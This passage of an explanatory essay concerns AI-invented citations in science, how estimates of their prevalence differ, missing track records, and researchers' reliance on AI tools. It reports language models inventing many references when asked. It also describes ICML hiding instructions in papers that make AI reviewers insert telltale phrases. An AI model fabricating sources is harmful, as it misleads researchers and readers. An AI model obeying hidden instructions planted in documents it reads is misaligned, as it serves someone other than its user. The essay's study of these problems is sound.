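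Some real works always fail such a search because their references are oddly formatted or no database lists them. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how many references were invented overall, without trying to identify individual ones. The share without a match was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose, and they attributed the increase to language models. For example, if 5 references in 1,000 used to fail and 8 in 1,000 fail now, the estimate is 3 in 1,000. Their data ended in August 2025, so their total for the year, 146,932, assumes that the trend continued.

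By that August, an estimated 1.91 per cent of references on SSRN were invented, compared with 0.39 per cent on arXiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv. The invented references were mostly spread over many papers, a few in each, among real ones. Peer review removed few of them. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the journal version.

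Estimates of the number of fabricated references depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the study by Zhao and colleagues with one in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues. Both teams searched PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in total, across 2,810 papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* team counted individual fabrications and verified only references with a standard identifier, which many fabricated ones may lack. Zhao and colleagues extrapolated from a tenth of the library's papers, and their method would count any new source of failed matches as fabrication. The truth may well lie between the two, but both teams found a steep rise.

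Checking by hand gives even lower numbers. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), computing education researchers reviewed 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, though, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026). The Indian Express article *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells a detection tool, found 51 affected papers among 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 per cent.

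An invented reference shows that nobody looked up the source, but the paper's own results may still be sound. Results can also be unreliable in papers without AI-invented references. The psychology studies that failed to replicate in 2015 were published years before anyone could ask a chatbot for references. Zhao and colleagues point out that a real reference attached to a claim it doesn't support is harder to detect than an invented one and probably more common, and it does more direct damage to the argument.

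An invented reference also doesn't show that an AI system did the research, since a person may only have asked a chatbot for some citations. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, when researchers asked language models for references directly, the models invented between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of them. The rates in published papers are far lower, partly because most references don't come from a model and partly because many authors check the ones that do. Published rates therefore depend on how people use the models as well as on the models themselves. On arXiv, authors who cited non-existent works had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, so some of the errors may be due as much to inexperience as to the model.

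Retractions are an even poorer measure of AI's reliability. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions a publisher that retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023, and notes that AI makes such articles easy to produce. But retraction usually comes long after submission, so many of these articles probably predate the spread of chatbots. Retraction counts also miss false papers that nobody has challenged. Corrections likewise depend on somebody looking for errors, as when authors at ICML corrected papers after the 2026 reproductions.

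### Why everyday use leaves no track record

Scientists now use AI widely, but that use mostly doesn't build a track record by itself, because of what goes unrecorded.

Laboratories rarely publish AI-generated claims that fail their tests. Suppose a system generates 100 claims, half of them true, and a laboratory tests them all and catches 45 of the 50 false ones. It publishes the remaining 55, of which 91 per cent are true. A reader can tell from the published claims that the laboratory works carefully, but not that half of the system's claims were false.

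How much of the work AI did is usually unclear too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society and publisher, no longer asks authors to disclose that AI helped with the writing, but it does require them to describe in detail any use of AI in the research itself, such as designing experiments or generating data. Disclosure of research use is more useful for a track record, but it relies on honesty, and people have reasons to keep quiet. The machine-learning conference ICML bans some reviewers from using AI, and in 2026 its organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI system insert telltale phrases into a review. Semafor reports that they caught about 2 per cent of authors, who also serve as reviewers. This method could catch only people who pasted in a whole paper and left the phrases in the review.

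Checking is also slow compared with how long a model stays available. SCORE's teams repeated studies published between 2009 and 2018, and the results appeared in 2026. If anyone checks the AI-assisted findings of 2026 at that pace, the results will be about models that companies withdrew years earlier. Four of the ICML papers that SAI examined already depended on models that were no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments with the original models.

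In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) propose that journals and conferences collect a machine-readable record with each submission, showing which parts of the work used AI and how. They also want each research tool to come with a short statement of its intended use, known limitations and test results. They say there are no shared benchmarks yet for how often such tools invent references or misjudge earlier work, and that building them would take cooperation between publishers, societies and developers.

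These records would show what the AI did, but someone would have to attach results to show whether it was right. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a partial model. It asks participants to publish a logbook that goes through a paper claim by claim, and it invites several independent attempts on the same paper. Failed attempts stay visible next to successful ones. But the public leaderboard displays verified claims, which gives participants a reason to pick papers that look easy to confirm.

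Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient, so that outsiders can see which trials never reported a result. A laboratory could likewise register an AI system's claims, along with the model's version and the planned check, before testing them. The register would be useful even if half the entries were marked "never tested", because readers could see how much of the record is missing.

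### How researchers decide what to rely on

When an AI system has no track record, researchers rely on their own impressions of it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, using CoSLR, a system that helps people write systematic literature reviews and stops at set points for a person to approve its output. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants said that they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. If the participants were a random sample, the share among all such users would lie between about 23 and 48 per cent. The participants were students, researchers and people from industry. They were predicting their own behaviour, and may act differently when publishing a review under their own names.

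For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud as they worked for 60 to 90 minutes. The participants, mostly doctoral students, used two commercial tools to explore papers, choose research directions and judge AI-written summaries. The tools' uniformly confident tone made it hard to tell which statements needed checking, and participants often couldn't tell where a statement came from. Their trust was fragile and varied with the task.

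Most of this work started from papers close to the participants' own fields, where a researcher can compare a summary with what she already knows and notice if it leaves out a famous result. In a new domain she has much less to compare it with. A good impression formed in a familiar field is a small, informal track record, and like any track record, it may not carry over to an unfamiliar field.

Surveys like these measure reliance and provide no evidence about accuracy. A third of users might be willing to skip checking a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, or one that is right 55 per cent of the time but writes well. To learn whether people trust accurate statements more, researchers would have to ask them how much they trust particular statements, independently establish which are true, and see whether the trusted ones are true more often. Even the survey of 733 ICML authors that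 Qazinform reports, in which 35 per cent said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts, gives no count of the errors the tool missed or the sound passages it flagged.

Users' reliance on a system still affects how reliable the workflow is. Suppose 80 of a system's 100 summaries are accurate, and a careful reader approves all of those and catches 18 of the 20 inaccurate ones. About 2 per cent of the approved summaries are then wrong. If 35 per cent of users approve everything unread, as the CoSLR answers suggest they might, and the rest read carefully, about 9 per cent of all approved summaries are wrong. The software is the same in both cases, and its logs show human approval for each of these summaries whether or not anyone read it.
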